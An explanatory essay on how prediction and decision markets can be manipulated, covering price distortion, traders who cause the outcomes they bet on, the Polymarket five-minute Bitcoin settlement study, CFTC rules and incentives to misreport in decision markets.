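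As an invented example, suppose b is 100 dollars, strong evidence means a 70% chance of a severe season, weak evidence means 30%, and the other trader has no evidence of his own. If he believes the company's evidence is strong, the final price is higher, the government orders more vaccine and the company earns an extra 58 dollars. A company with weak evidence that reports 70% gives up only 34 dollars of expected trading profit. It would therefore lie, so the other trader can't simply trust a report of 70%.

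The company can solve this by reporting 80%. If its evidence were weak, that report would cost it 58 dollars, the most it could hope to gain. With strong evidence, the report costs only 2.82 dollars, because 80% is close to what the company believes. The other trader can therefore conclude that the evidence is strong. He moves the price back to 70%, which is correct, and makes an expected 2.82 dollars. Chen and colleagues compare this to the economist Michael Spence's account of education, in which employers can identify able workers because they take degrees that would not be worthwhile for less able ones.

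An equilibrium of this kind does not always exist. Each kind of evidence has a highest report that could be worth making, and Chen and colleagues prove that the company can reveal its evidence only if this limit is at least as high for strong evidence as for weak. The condition fails when a company with weak evidence expects to gain much more from being believed than a company with strong evidence does. Even when the condition holds, other equilibria exist in which the company makes the same report whatever it knows, so the other trader learns nothing from it.

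The researchers consider the informative equilibria more natural. One reason is that these equilibria maximize the two traders' combined expected payoff whenever the outside gain is convex in the price, meaning that each further rise in the price is worth at least as much as the last. This gives the traders a reason to prefer such an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that real traders would reach one.

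All of this also requires everyone to know that the company has something to gain. Suppose instead that the first trader may be either a vaccine company or a disinterested doctor. A doctor with strong evidence reports 70%. A company with weak evidence can imitate the doctor at a cost of 34 dollars and may gain as much as 58, so the other trader has to discount every report of 70%, including the honest ones. Chen and colleagues prove that if the outside gain is large enough, some information is always lost when it is uncertain whether the trader has a stake. This version seems closer to a public exchange where traders use pseudonyms. It is an argument for making traders disclose what they stand to gain from the price, as far as that can be checked.

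### Whether other traders correct the price

Hanson has argued that attempts at manipulation can make a price more accurate. Someone who pays 70 cents for a contract worth 60 cents is offering a profit to anyone who knows its value and sells to them. On this view, if traders expect such offers, more of them will find it worthwhile to research what contracts are worth, and the manipulator's losses will pay for that research.

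The profit a trader can expect from correcting a manipulated price depends heavily on the size of the distortion. Suppose the true chance is 50% and the market uses a logarithmic market maker with b set to 100 dollars. A trader who corrects a price of 70% expects to make 8.72 dollars. A trader who corrects a price of 55% expects only 50 cents, about a seventeenth as much for a distortion a quarter of the size. Hanson's argument is therefore most convincing for crude manipulation. If a manipulator moves the price by only a few points, other traders may not bother to correct it.

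Traders also earn less by correcting a wrong price if people have already reacted to it. Suppose again that f(r) = 0.3 + 0.5r and a manipulator has pushed the price from 60% to 70%. If people act on that price and can't take their actions back, the true chance is now 65%, so the price is five points too high instead of ten. The expected reward for correcting it falls from $2.26 to $0.58. A trader who moves the price to 65% makes it accurate, but the event stays five points more likely than it would have been without the manipulation.

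Laboratory evidence initially favored Hanson's side. Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) gave student traders different pieces of information about an asset's value and let them trade. In some sessions, half of the traders earned a bonus that rose with the median transaction price. According to Chen and colleagues, these manipulators tried to raise prices, but the other traders compensated by accepting trades at lower prices, and prices were no less accurate. The other traders knew that manipulators were present and would try to raise the price, but not who they were.

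That experiment has an important weakness, which is that single-asset markets like the one it used did not fully combine the traders' information even without manipulators, so there was less accuracy to lose. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2021) point this out in *Manipulation and (mis)trust in prediction markets*. They also describe an experiment by Deck, Lin and Porter (2013) in which observers used market prices to make forecasts. Prices carried some useful information in markets without manipulators. When manipulators were present, prices carried none, and inexperienced observers' forecasts tended to point away from the truth.

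Field tests have also produced conflicting results. The economist Colin Camerer placed large bets on randomly chosen horses at racetracks and cancelled them about 12 minutes later. The effect on the odds disappeared within roughly 20 minutes. *How manipulable are prediction markets?* reports a much larger test on Manifold, a platform with about 10,000 active users at the time, where people traded in a play currency they could turn into charitable donations. The researchers randomly assigned 817 markets to receive a "yes" bet that raised the price by five percentage points, a "no" bet that lowered it by five, or no bet. They recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

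Prices moved back toward where they would have been, quickly in the first week and then more slowly. But after 60 days, they were still higher in the markets where the researchers had bet "yes" than in the untouched ones, and lower where they had bet "no". A follow-up in markets whose currency was worth real dollars gave broadly similar results, so play money does not seem to explain the lasting effect.

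The researchers' explanation is that traders learn from prices. A trader who sees a contract at 55% may suspect that someone has information she lacks, and raise her own estimate instead of betting against the price. The researchers think the effects of their bets may have lasted because a five-point change left most prices plausible, and that a very large shock might have persuaded fewer people. This fits the fact that a trader earns little by correcting a small error. It may also explain the difference from the racetrack, where races are repeated and bettors probably agreed more closely on what the odds should be.

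Prices were harder to manipulate and recovered better in markets with more traders, more trading and more comments, and where another platform had a market on the same question. Traders with an outside estimate have less need to guess what a price movement means. They have no such estimate when a market is the only source of probabilities, which the researchers note is the case for many important questions. This is a problem for anyone who wants a market for information they can't get elsewhere.

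### How much money it takes

The number of traders can be misleading, because one of them may have most of the money. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* simulates a market on an election in which 100 well-informed bettors trade with one "whale", a bettor with far more money than anyone else and a fixed opinion that is ten points too high. The researchers varied the whale's share of the total capital and ran 100 simulations at each level. The whale needed about 40% of the capital, or roughly 67 times the average bettor's budget, to cause a meaningful error in the price.

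The 40% figure depends on the whale's opinion as well as on its budget. In the model, a bettor's order is proportional to her budget and to the gap between her estimate and the price. The price settles where purchases balance sales, which gives

error in the price = whale's share of capital × error in the whale's estimate.

The whale, with 40% of the capital and an estimate ten points too high, raises the price by four points. But a deliberate manipulator can overstate the chance by much more. If the true chance is 50% and she trades as though the event were certain, the same formula implies that she needs only 10% of the capital to raise the price by five points. The researchers did not model deliberate manipulation, so their result is more reassuring about stubborn bettors than about strategic ones.

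The error lasts longer when other bettors are reluctant to revise their opinions. The researchers also let bettors copy the market price to varying degrees, in a market where the whale had 30% of the capital. Light or moderate copying made little difference to the recovery. When bettors relied on the price entirely, it swung back and forth and took longer to settle.

Well-informed bettors made higher profits when the whale was present, as Hanson's argument requires. The simulation fixed the number of bettors, so it can't show whether those profits would attract more informed traders.

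Real markets differ widely in how much a single trader can stake. Much of the evidence that prediction markets are accurate comes from exchanges that capped each person's stake at a few thousand dollars or less. In October 2024, Kalshi advertised that individuals could trade up to $7 million per contract, and corporations and investment firms up to $100 million. The researchers suggest limiting trade sizes or total budgets, especially for elections. Such a limit would also help meet the small-trader theorem's condition that each trader hold only a small share of the capital. The limit works only if the exchange can stop one person from trading through several accounts.

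### When suspicion does the damage

A price is useful for decisions only if people are willing to act on it. Choo and colleagues tested this with groups of eight traders and four managers. In each round, one of three possible states was true. Half of the traders learned that one particular state was false, and the other half learned that a second state was false, so together they had enough information to identify the true one. They traded a contract on each state for two minutes. The managers saw the transaction prices and voted for one of three policies, each suited to a different state, or for the status quo.

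Each manager earned 400 units if the managers chose the policy that matched the true state, lost 400 if they chose the wrong policy, and earned 100 if they kept the status quo. A manager who cared only about expected earnings should have preferred a policy to the status quo only if she thought it was at least 62.5% likely to be right. In some rounds, two of the traders were manipulators, who each earned 1,000 units if the managers chose the policy for the state the manipulators knew to be false. In half of the sessions, everyone learned whether manipulators were active. In the others, only the potential manipulators knew, and everyone else was told only that there was a 50% chance.

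The table gives the share of the 196 markets in which the contract on the true state closed with the highest price.

| | Everyone knows whether manipulators are active | Others know only that the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No manipulators | 93% | 95% |
| Manipulators | 75% | 68% |

Two manipulators among eight traders did substantial damage and profited from it. They earned 605 units on average when everyone knew about them and 667 when the others could only suspect them, compared with about 250 if they had not traded and the managers had chosen the right policy. They mostly made the prices harder to tell apart, and did not reliably push the false state's price above the true one's. Telling everyone about the manipulators helped a little, which is the direction Chen and colleagues' theory would suggest.

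Even so, the prices remained worth following. Managers who always chose the policy with the highest-priced contract would have earned about 200 units a round at 75% accuracy and about 144 at 68%, both more than they would have earned by keeping the status quo. But managers often ignored the prices or voted against them. In rounds with manipulators, they earned less on average than if they had kept the status quo.

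Suspicion reduced managers' earnings even when it was mistaken. In rounds where there were no manipulators but the managers couldn't be sure of that, the highest price was right 95% of the time, yet the managers still earned 37% less than they could have with the right policy. Other traders can't fix this by correcting prices, because the prices needed almost no correction. Choo and colleagues cite a related experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu (2020), in which some participants had reasons to mislead the others. Markets combined information better than group discussion did, but the participants said they trusted the groups more.

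## Betting on an outcome and then causing it

Someone who pushes a price away from the event's true probability loses money to traders who correct it. A trader who can influence the event can avoid this loss by making her bet more likely to win. If she buys at 20% and then raises the chance to 70%, a price of 70% is correct and nobody can expect to profit by betting against it. Competition therefore gives little protection against outcome manipulation, and a busier market gives her more people to bet against.

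### When causing the event pays

Suppose a trader holds N contracts that each pay one dollar if an event happens. By acting, she can raise its probability from p₀ to p₁, at a cost of C dollars. This raises the expected value of her contracts by N × (p₁ − p₀), so acting pays if

N × (p₁ − p₀) > C.

If she holds 100,000 contracts and her act raises the chance of the event from 20% to 70%, the left side is $50,000. The right side includes the time and money she spends, anything else she loses if the event happens, and the expected penalty. If she has a 5% chance of being caught and the other terms on the right are zero, the penalty has to exceed $1 million to deter her. The same calculation applies to any trader, human or AI, that can act outside the market.

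The price she paid for the contracts doesn't appear in the condition, because she has already spent that money when she decides whether to act. The price matters only to someone planning the whole scheme. If buying 100,000 contracts pushes their average price up to 30 cents, the scheme earns her 100,000 × (0.70 − 0.30) = $40,000 before costs. But once she owns the contracts, acting is still worth $50,000. A trader who bought them honestly therefore has just as much reason to interfere as one who planned to from the start.

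The condition also implies that small events one person can easily control are much easier to manipulate than large ones, provided that other people will bet enough money on them. If a voter in a large election has a one in ten million chance of changing the result, voting adds one cent to the value of 100,000 contracts. A person who writes a speech can raise the chance that it includes a certain phrase from 20% to 100%, which adds $80,000 to the value of the same number of contracts and takes almost no effort.

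Bets on failure are often easier to fulfil than bets on success. Suppose a product ships on time only if ten engineers all finish their parts, and each independently has a 95% chance of finishing. The chance of shipping on time is then 60%. If one engineer makes sure she finishes, it rises to 63%, which adds about $3,150 to the value of 100,000 "on time" contracts that pay $1 each. If she deliberately doesn't finish, it falls to zero, which adds about $60,000 to the value of 100,000 "late" contracts. It is also hard to prove that she failed on purpose, since engineers often miss deadlines.

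How much she can win depends on who takes the other side of her bets. Suppose she trades with a logarithmic market maker with b set to $100 and a current price of 20%. Even if she is certain of the outcome and buys 100,000 contracts, she wins at most 100 × ln(1/0.2) = $160.94, because each purchase raises the price of the next. Some of that money comes from earlier traders who moved the price down to 20%. If the market opened at 50% and nobody else has traded, the most she can win is $69.31, which is the sponsor's maximum loss. A company can therefore run a small internal market without giving anyone much reason to delay a product. An open exchange has no such cap, so she can win as much as other people will stake against her.

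### Payments that never reward harm

A sponsor might instead look for a way to pay forecasters that never rewards them for doing damage. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied this problem in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. Their examples are a market on whether a terrorist attack will happen, which might encourage terrorism, and a company's market on whether a product will be released successfully, which might encourage sabotage. They call a mechanism principal-aligned if it gives nobody an incentive to take actions that are bad for the sponsor (the "principal"), and they characterize all the proper scoring rules with this property.

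The Brier rule can reward a forecaster for causing a bad outcome. An engineer who reports a 20% chance that the product will ship on time scores −0.64 if it does and −0.04 if it doesn't, so she gains 0.6 by delaying it. A simple rule without this flaw pays her 2r − r² if the product ships on time and −r² if it doesn't, where r is her report. If she believes the chance is p, she expects 2pr − r², which is highest at r = p, so the rule is strictly proper. Whatever she reports, she gets 2r more if the product ships on time than if it doesn't, so she never gains by delaying it.

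Paying many people this way can be expensive. Shi and colleagues prove that with n participants, a principal-aligned mechanism can cost the sponsor on the order of n times as much as one without this protection. They find a similar result when the sponsor's preferences are uncertain or the participants can take only certain actions.

In Hanson's market maker, each trader receives the score of her own forecast and pays the score of the forecast she replaces. Suppose the market maker uses the new rule and a trader lowers the forecast from 70% to 40%. If the product ships on time, she receives 0.64 and pays 0.91, for a loss of 0.27. If it doesn't, she gains 0.33. She therefore profits from a delay, even though the new rule on its own never rewards one. The sponsor could avoid this by not charging traders for the forecasts they replace, but would then have to pay every forecaster in full, which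 is where the extra cost comes from.

An ordinary exchange can't be principal-aligned, because for every trader who gains if the event happens, another gains if it doesn't. The exchange can only try to ensure that the people who would profit from harm can't cause it.

### Two traders who decide the outcome

The condition above applies to a manipulator acting alone. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, analyzed markets in which two traders jointly decide the outcome. They extended the analysis in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016). Their model fits an experiment in which students traded on the share of "up" ratings that an instructor would receive from students.

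Suppose Alice and Bob are the only two people who rate a course, and each has a private opinion of it. A contract pays one dollar if both rate the course "up", 50 cents if only one does, and nothing if neither does. Alice trades first, with a market maker whose price starts at 50 cents. Bob then either trades or stays out, and Alice knows how likely he is to trade. If he stays out, he rates the course honestly, but anyone who has traded gives whichever rating earns them more money.

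If Alice raises the price, she will then rate the course "up" whatever she thinks of it, because a higher outcome pays her more. Bob can work this out, so he knows that he can decide the result. Under the logarithmic rule with b at 100 dollars, his profit depends on where Alice leaves the price:

| Alice's price | Bob's profit if he also rates "up" | Bob's profit if he rates "down" |
|---|---|---|
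| 70% | $35.67 | $8.72 |
| 80% | $22.31 | $22.31 |
| 90% | $10.54 | $51.08 |

The highest price at which Bob will go along with Alice is 80%. If he is likely to trade, she moves the price to 80%, and he moves it to 100%. They both rate the course "up", so Alice earns $47.00 and Bob earns $22.31. Together they take $69.31, the most the market maker can lose. Alice can also do the reverse by moving the price down to 20%. They don't need to communicate. Bob's opinion of the course has no effect on his rating, and Alice's matters only because it helps her guess how he would rate the course if he didn't trade.

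When both of them trade, the closing price is exactly right, even though the ratings show almost nothing about the course. Someone who checked the market's track record would see only accurate forecasts.

The two divide the money differently under other scoring rules. Alice gets 68% under the logarithmic rule, 75% under the quadratic rule and 78% under the spherical rule, another common one.

Chakraborty and Das prove that there is also an informative equilibrium, in which Alice sets the price at the share of "up" ratings she really expects. This equilibrium requires Bob to be very likely to stay out of the market. Under the logarithmic rule, the probability that he stays out must be above 83% if Alice thinks there is a 52% chance that his honest rating would be "up", and above 96% if she thinks there is an 82% chance. A probability below 80% is never enough. In this equilibrium, others can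 work out Alice's private information from her price, as long as her opinion helps predict Bob's. But her rating still follows her bet, and if Bob trades, his rating follows his bet too.

Chakraborty and Das acknowledge that giving two people complete control over the outcome is close to a worst case. They also sketch a version in which people who don't trade help decide the outcome, and find the same two kinds of equilibrium. Adding traders who have no control over the outcome has a limited effect. Those who trade before Alice only change the price she starts from, and those who trade after Bob don't affect what either of them does.

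### From a basketball game to the price of Bitcoin

A manipulator may need to control only a small part of an event, as one sports betting case shows. In 2024, Jontay Porter of the Toronto Raptors left a basketball game early, claiming an injury. He had taken three rebounds, and associates of his had bet that he would take fewer than 4.5. Leaving early was enough to win the bet, regardless of how well he played or whether his team won. The scheme came to light because a bookmaker noticed unusually heavy betting on a minor player and alerted the NBA, which banned Porter for life.

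It can be unclear whether a trader manipulated an outcome or only knew it in advance. Boise State Public Radio's *What a fake poll reveals about worries around prediction markets* (2026) reports that former congressman George Santos bet against his own attendance at the State of the Union address, and it treats the bet as insider trading. That description is right if he had already decided not to go, but if the bet gave him a reason to stay away, it was outcome manipulation. The trade looks the same in both cases, and staying home takes no effort.

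Gannon Van Dyke, a master sergeant, was charged over his bets on the US operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro. His case is closer to pure insider trading, since a master sergeant doesn't decide whether such an operation goes ahead. Boise State Public Radio mentions Donald Trump's teleprompter operator, who profited from bets on the president's prepared remarks. The operator knew the words in advance, but a speechwriter could also have changed them.

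The most detailed evidence of outcome manipulation comes from Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts, which began trading in February 2026. Each pays one dollar if Bitcoin ends a five-minute window at or above its starting price. Until August, the contracts settled on a single reading from Chainlink, a service that combines prices from many exchanges. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, by researchers at Stanford and Singapore Management University, examines trading on Binance, the largest crypto exchange, in the final ten seconds of each window.

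After the contracts launched, the imbalance between buying and selling in those ten seconds, relative to the rest of the window, was about 50% larger than before Polymarket offered any contracts of this kind. The effect was strongest in the 6% of windows where the contract was still close to even and a small push could decide it. About a quarter of the price movement in these windows, and a tenth in the others, then reversed within ten seconds, which doesn't usually happen when real news moves prices.

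The researchers then picked out the tenth of windows (1,613 of 16,073) with the largest burst of trading at the end, compared with normal trading earlier in the same window. In about half of them, the burst pushed the price against the side that Polymarket traders favored. The table shows how often the less likely side won.

| Favored side's price ten seconds before the end | Less likely side wins in normal windows | Less likely side wins after a large push toward it |
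|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 41% | 65% |
| 60–70% | 29% | 68% |
| 70–80% | 18% | 54% |
| 80–90% | 9% | 54% |
| 90–100% | 1% | 34% |

A large trade against the favored side would overturn some outcomes whatever the trader's motive, so these win rates alone don't establish manipulation. The timing and the reversals make a deliberate push more likely. The main innocent explanation is that professional traders were buying or selling Bitcoin to hedge the contracts they had sold. But once one side is more than 90% likely to win, the contract's value barely responds to small changes in the price of Bitcoin, so these traders would have little to hedge. Hedgers would also probably trade throughout the window, not only at the end.

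The researchers identified 821 of about 243,000 accounts as probable manipulators. Over two months, these accounts made $8.2 million in the suspicious windows, while ordinary traders lost $7.6 million. This evidence is weaker because some of the 821 may just have been lucky. An account qualified if it had traded in at least five suspicious windows and made at least $2,000 from them in total. The researchers point out that the same accounts only broke even in normal windows, but lucky accounts would do that too.

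A trader can also change the recorded answer without influencing the event. In March 2025, people had bet $7 million on Polymarket on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Trump before April. The cryptocurrency news site The Block reported that the market's estimate of the chance rose from 9% to 100% in about a day and that the market resolved to "yes", though Ukraine had not officially agreed. On Polymarket, anyone could propose an answer by posting a $750 bond, and if someone disputed it, holders of a token called UMA could vote on the result. Users alleged that a large holder had used his votes to make his own bet win. Polymarket admitted that the answer was not what people had expected, but it refused refunds because this "wasn't a market failure". If the allegation is true, the holder only had to swing a vote among token holders, however hard it would have been to arrange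 a minerals deal. Chakraborty and Das had pointed out the same weakness in 2016 in Augur, another platform where the people who vote on the answer can also bet on it.

### Whether manipulation is rare, costly and easy to detect

Defenders of prediction markets reply that people can already profit from a company's failure by betting against its shares, yet sabotage is rare. This argument is fairly convincing for large events, because few people can do much to change a national election or a large company's profits, and those who can usually have more to lose than they could win by betting. But prediction markets also list many small events that one person can decide, and the comparison is much weaker for those.

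Nobody knows how often manipulation happens. The known cases are a poor guide because they disproportionately involve careless people. Porter's associates might have escaped notice if they had bet less. The Bitcoin study doesn't provide a rate either, since the top tenth of windows it examined was a conventional cutoff, not an estimate of how many were manipulated.

The Bitcoin contracts show that manipulation can be cheaper than it looks. In a typical five-minute window, people traded about 105,000 one-dollar contracts on Polymarket and $3.15 million of Bitcoin on Binance. A manipulator can still profit from moving the larger market because she only has to move the price in the last few seconds. She usually doesn't have to move it much, since in half of all windows Bitcoin ended within 0.066% of where it began. She can also sell the Bitcoin afterward. If she buys $1 million of it and loses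 0.05% when she sells, the push costs her $500. If she holds 5,000 contracts and the push raises their chance of winning from 10% to 34%, she gains an average of $1,200 before fees. The suspicious windows were more common overnight and at weekends, when fewer people trade and the price is easier to move.

Exchanges can detect suspicious trading more easily than they can prove who did it or why. Polymarket's trades are recorded on a public blockchain, which shows account addresses but not names. The researchers published their first version at the end of June 2026, more than four months after the five-minute contracts launched, and still could not observe traders' intentions.

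A hoax in August 2026 shows the limits of what exchanges can check. A 21-year-old man published invented election polls under the name of a fake company, and people suspected he was trying to profit from bets. Boise State Public Radio reports that Kalshi checked his account and found no bets on those races. Polymarket's US app also verifies users' identities, but its larger overseas platform allows anonymous trading, and the company was still looking for any activity there. Neither exchange could easily rule out a bet by a friend.

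Kalshi responded that its markets had barely reacted to the fake polls. It also said that when a trader put more than a million dollars on one candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, the odds moved for only nine seconds. Both examples are about price manipulation, so they don't show that a market could withstand someone able to change the election result.

### What exchanges and regulators can do

The most direct safeguard is to ban people from betting on events they control. Kalshi bars political staffers from betting on their own races and says it has blocked dozens of people who tried to trade on inside information. In Chakraborty and Das's model, keeping Bob out of the market makes the price informative. But a banned trader can ask a friend to place the bet, as Porter's case suggests. A ban also removes some of the best-informed traders, since people who can influence an event often know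 the most about it. And it doesn't help with Bitcoin, because anyone with enough money can move the price.

Position limits cap the number of contracts each trader can hold. If an act costs $5,000 and raises the probability by 50 points, a limit of 10,000 contracts removes the profit. The limit has to be much lower for events that are cheap to control. When an act costs nothing, as when a politician skips a speech, only a limit of zero would work.

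There was less sign of manipulation in longer Bitcoin contracts. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contracts used the same settlement rule, but last-minute trading on Binance rose only about 7%, with no detectable effect on the price. In the researchers' model, this is because a push only matters if the price is close to the threshold at the end. Longer contracts give ordinary trading more time to move the price far from the threshold, so as contract length increases, the chance that a push decides the outcome eventually falls to zero.

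Averaging the settlement price worked even better. In August 2026, about a month after Bloomberg reported on the study, Polymarket began settling the five-minute contracts on an average over the final 60 seconds. A push in the last ten seconds now counts for only a sixth as much. The bursts of trading largely disappeared, and the pushes that remained no longer overturned more outcomes than usual. Manipulators did not seem to adapt by spreading their trades over the full minute. The researchers report that accounts they had identified as manipulators made $7.4 million in the 79 days before the change and $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Some of that fall is to be expected, because the researchers had picked those accounts for their earlier profits.

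Some other exchanges already use similar protections. CME Group's hourly contracts settle on an average over the final 30 seconds or minute, and Nasdaq's yes/no options on the Nasdaq-100 share index settle on the price from its closing auction, where many people's orders are combined. This approach works only for outcomes that can be averaged, such as prices, and not for events such as George Santos attending a speech.

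The remaining option is not to allow betting on the question at all. In 2003, the US defense research agency DARPA abandoned a planned market on political events in the Middle East after critics called it "terrorism futures". US law now lets the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) block some contracts because of their subject. On 4 December 2026, it approved a final rule on how it will do this. Newsroom America's *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities* (2026) gives the rule's title as "Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations". According to The Block's *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule* (2026), the rule limits contracts related to terrorism, assassination, war and gaming, and takes effect in 60 days.

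These categories cover some of the most harmful things a trader might do for money, but they have little to do with how easy an event is to manipulate. A contract on whether a politician will attend a speech doesn't obviously belong to any of them. The main protection for such contracts is still the older "not readily susceptible to manipulation" rule, which CFTC staff reaffirmed for prediction markets in 2026. The five-minute Bitcoin study argues that contracts on asset prices raise the problem this rule is meant to prevent.

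Amanda Fischer of Better Markets, a group that campaigns for financial reform, would go further and ban all election markets as contrary to the public interest. A national election is among the hardest events for one trader to change, so the case for a ban rests on how serious the consequences would be if one did.

Several states and the federal government also disagree about who should police bets on sport. The states say prediction markets are running illegal gambling businesses, while the federal government says their contracts are financial products under the CFTC's authority. Courts have disagreed, and the Supreme Court may take up the question. The CFTC's new rule defines "gaming" as the game itself and not as betting in general, a definition that Kalshi's general counsel expects to help the company in court. In the same week, the CFTC proposed another rule, on fraud and dishonest markets.

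Tupikova (2026), in *CFTC Finalises Event Contract Data Reporting Rule*, reports that from 29 January 2027 prediction-market contracts will come under the reporting system for futures, and exchanges will also have to collect data on traders' identities. That should make it harder to avoid a ban or a position limit by opening several accounts. But it won't reveal that a trader is betting on behalf of a friend who controls the outcome, and it won't cover people who trade anonymously on platforms outside the CFTC's control.

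## Markets that choose the action, and why misreporting pays

In a decision market, a trader can influence the outcome just by trading, because someone else reads the prices and acts on them. She doesn't have to take any action outside the market, such as delaying a product or pushing the price of Bitcoin. A ban on betting by people who control the event doesn't cover her, since she has no control over it except through the price.

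Robin Hanson posted the idea online in April 1996 and developed it in a 1999 article, "Decision Markets". He reasoned that information is valuable mainly when it informs a specific decision, so markets should be most useful when they estimate the outcome of each available choice. Hanson (2026) writes in *My Best Idea* that he expects this idea to have more impact than any of his others, but that real trials began only in the last few years.

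### From prices to a decision

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, use the example of a manager who will hire one of two developers, A or B, and wants a project to finish on time. The market works like this:

1. The manager opens two markets. One forecasts the chance of finishing on time if she hires A, and the other forecasts it if she hires B.
2. People trade in both markets until they close.
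3. The manager compares the closing prices and hires the developer with the higher one.
4. The market on that developer pays out according to whether the project finishes on time. The other market is void, so its traders get their money back.

The manager can't settle the second market, because nobody will ever see how the rejected developer would have done.

*Policy Markets* (Hanson, 1996) showed how to get the same effect without refunds. Its example is the chance of war if Bill Clinton wins the presidential election. One contract pays a dollar if Clinton wins and there is a war, and another pays a dollar if he wins and there isn't. Together they pay a dollar whenever Clinton wins. If the pair costs 60 cents and the "Clinton and war" contract costs 12 cents, the chance of war given a Clinton victory is 12/60, or 20%. Someone who swaps pairs for "Clinton and war" contracts at those prices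 is betting only on war. If Clinton loses, the pairs she gave up and the contracts she received are all worthless, so she neither gains nor loses from the swap.

Hanson's *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* describes futarchy, a system in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and a proposed policy becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would raise that measure.

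Voiding the market on a rejected action weakens the incentive to report honestly. A trader who states a false price for an action normally expects to lose money when the action's outcome is known. If her false price persuades the manager to choose something else, she loses no money, because that outcome is never observed and her trades are voided.

### Why an expert would hide the best action

Othman and Sandholm (2010), in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, first worked out this problem for a single expert who wants only a good score and doesn't care which action the decision-maker takes. In their example, action 1 has a 50% chance of success and action 2 has a 25% chance. The decision-maker takes whichever action the expert says is more likely to succeed, then pays her for her forecast of that action using the logarithmic scoring rule.

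If she is honest, he takes action 1 and her expected score is ln 0.5 = −0.693. But she can report 20% for action 1 and 25% for action 2. He then takes action 2, for which her forecast is correct, and her expected score is

0.25 × ln 0.25 + 0.75 × ln 0.75 = −0.562.

She scores better by lying, and the decision-maker's chance of success falls from 50% to 25%. He would have trouble noticing, because her only false forecast is for an action he didn't take. If he checked many such decisions, he would find that the actions she rated at 25% succeeded about a quarter of the time.

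She has the same motive as a forecaster with influence who exaggerates, since forecasts of predictable events earn better scores. Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric scoring rule removes this motive when the decision-maker always takes the action with the highest forecast. A symmetric rule treats success and failure alike, so an honest forecast of 25% earns the same on average as an honest forecast of 75%. If the rule is also strictly proper, an honest forecast earns the least on average at 50%, so the expert prefers an action that will probably fail to one that is equally likely to succeed or fail.

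With one expert, a rule that treats success and failure differently can do better. Shi and colleagues' sabotage-proof rule, which pays 2r − r² for success and −r² for failure, gives an honest forecaster p² on average. She expects 0.25 if the decision-maker takes action 1 and 0.0625 if he takes action 2, so she wants him to take action 1, which is the better action. He makes the right choice, though she still has no reason to be precise about the action he rejects.

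### The last trader's free lie

This solution fails in a market because each trader also pays the score of the forecast she replaces. Under the rule just described, a trader who moves a price from q to the true chance p expects to gain (p − q)². Her gain depends on how wrong the old price was, so she would like the decision-maker to take the action whose price was furthest from the truth, even if another action is better.

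Suppose a market maker uses the logarithmic rule, with b set to 100 dollars. Action 1 trades at 50%, which is its true chance. Action 2 trades at 45%, but its true chance is 25%. The last trader knows both true chances.

| What she does | Action 1 price | Action 2 price | Action taken | True chance of success | Her expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects action 2 | 50% | 25% | 1 | 50% | $0 |
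| Also pushes action 1 down | 20% | 25% | 2 | 25% | $8.57 |
| Same, but someone then corrects action 1 | 50% | 25% | 1 | 50% | −$22.31 |

If she trades honestly, the market she corrects is voided and she earns nothing. She can instead push action 1 down to 20%, so that the market on action 2 counts. Her correction there earns 0.086b, and her false trade on action 1 is voided. She earns less than nine dollars by halving the chance of success, which might cost the decision-maker millions.

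The trader can also profit by misreporting the price of the action that the decision-maker ends up taking. Suppose that action 2 trades at 10%, its true chance is 45%, and action 1 is still correctly at 50%. Raising action 2 to 45% earns her nothing, because the decision-maker takes action 1. If she raises it to 51%, he takes action 2 and she expects to make $39.88. That is only about 72 cents less than she would expect to make at the correct price if he took action 2 anyway.

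Othman and Sandholm prove that no scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate a worse action's chance of success when a market maker pays each trader for the change she makes to the price and the action with the highest price is chosen. Chen and colleagues extend the result to every decision rule that sometimes gives an action no chance of being taken. If two traders disagree only about such an action, they expect the same payment from any given report, so no payment rule can make each of them strictly prefer to report her own belief. Giving every action some chance of being chosen at random solves the problem, but the decision maker must then sometimes knowingly take a bad action.

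A trader can have this incentive without wanting action 2. In the hiring example, the prices are 60% for developer A and 80% for developer B. Suppose a trader agrees with B's price but thinks A's should be 70%. If she raises A's price to 70% and pushes B's below that, the manager hires A and she expects to make $2.16, even if she doesn't know either developer or care which one gets the job.

The table's bottom row shows why trading last matters. If someone else knows that action 1's true chance is 50%, he can buy it at 20% and push the price back up, for an expected profit of $22.31 at her expense. With these figures, her lie pays only if she thinks the chance of such a correction is below about 28%, so she wants to trade seconds before the close. A later trader with only a rough idea of the true chance might instead take the low price as a sign that she has learned something bad about action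 1.

### Manipulation in the laboratory

Teschner, Rothschild and Gimpel (2017), in *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets*, tested whether people would exploit this incentive. The experiment used two urns of 100 balls, each with either 32 or 68 black ones. A computer played a decision-maker whose goal was to draw a black ball. Participants knew how many black balls each urn held, and traded with a logarithmic market maker in one market per urn.

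The researchers made manipulation easy. They recruited workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk and dropped nearly half for failing a test on the rules. The trading screen showed the expected payout in each market. Where lying paid more than honest trading, it paid about five times as much on average.

In the first experiment, 398 people each traded alone for eight rounds. The researchers varied how the computer used the prices. In two versions the prices had no effect on the decision, so traders had no reason to lie. The table shows how often the worse urn ended with the higher price, and how often the computer chose the worse urn when it followed its own rule.

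| How the computer chose | Worse urn had the higher price | Worse urn chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Drew from both urns | 17.4% | – |
| Tossed a fair coin | 18.9% | 50.0% |
| At random, but favoring the higher price | 21.5% | 40.2% |
| Always took the higher price | 21.8% | 21.8% |

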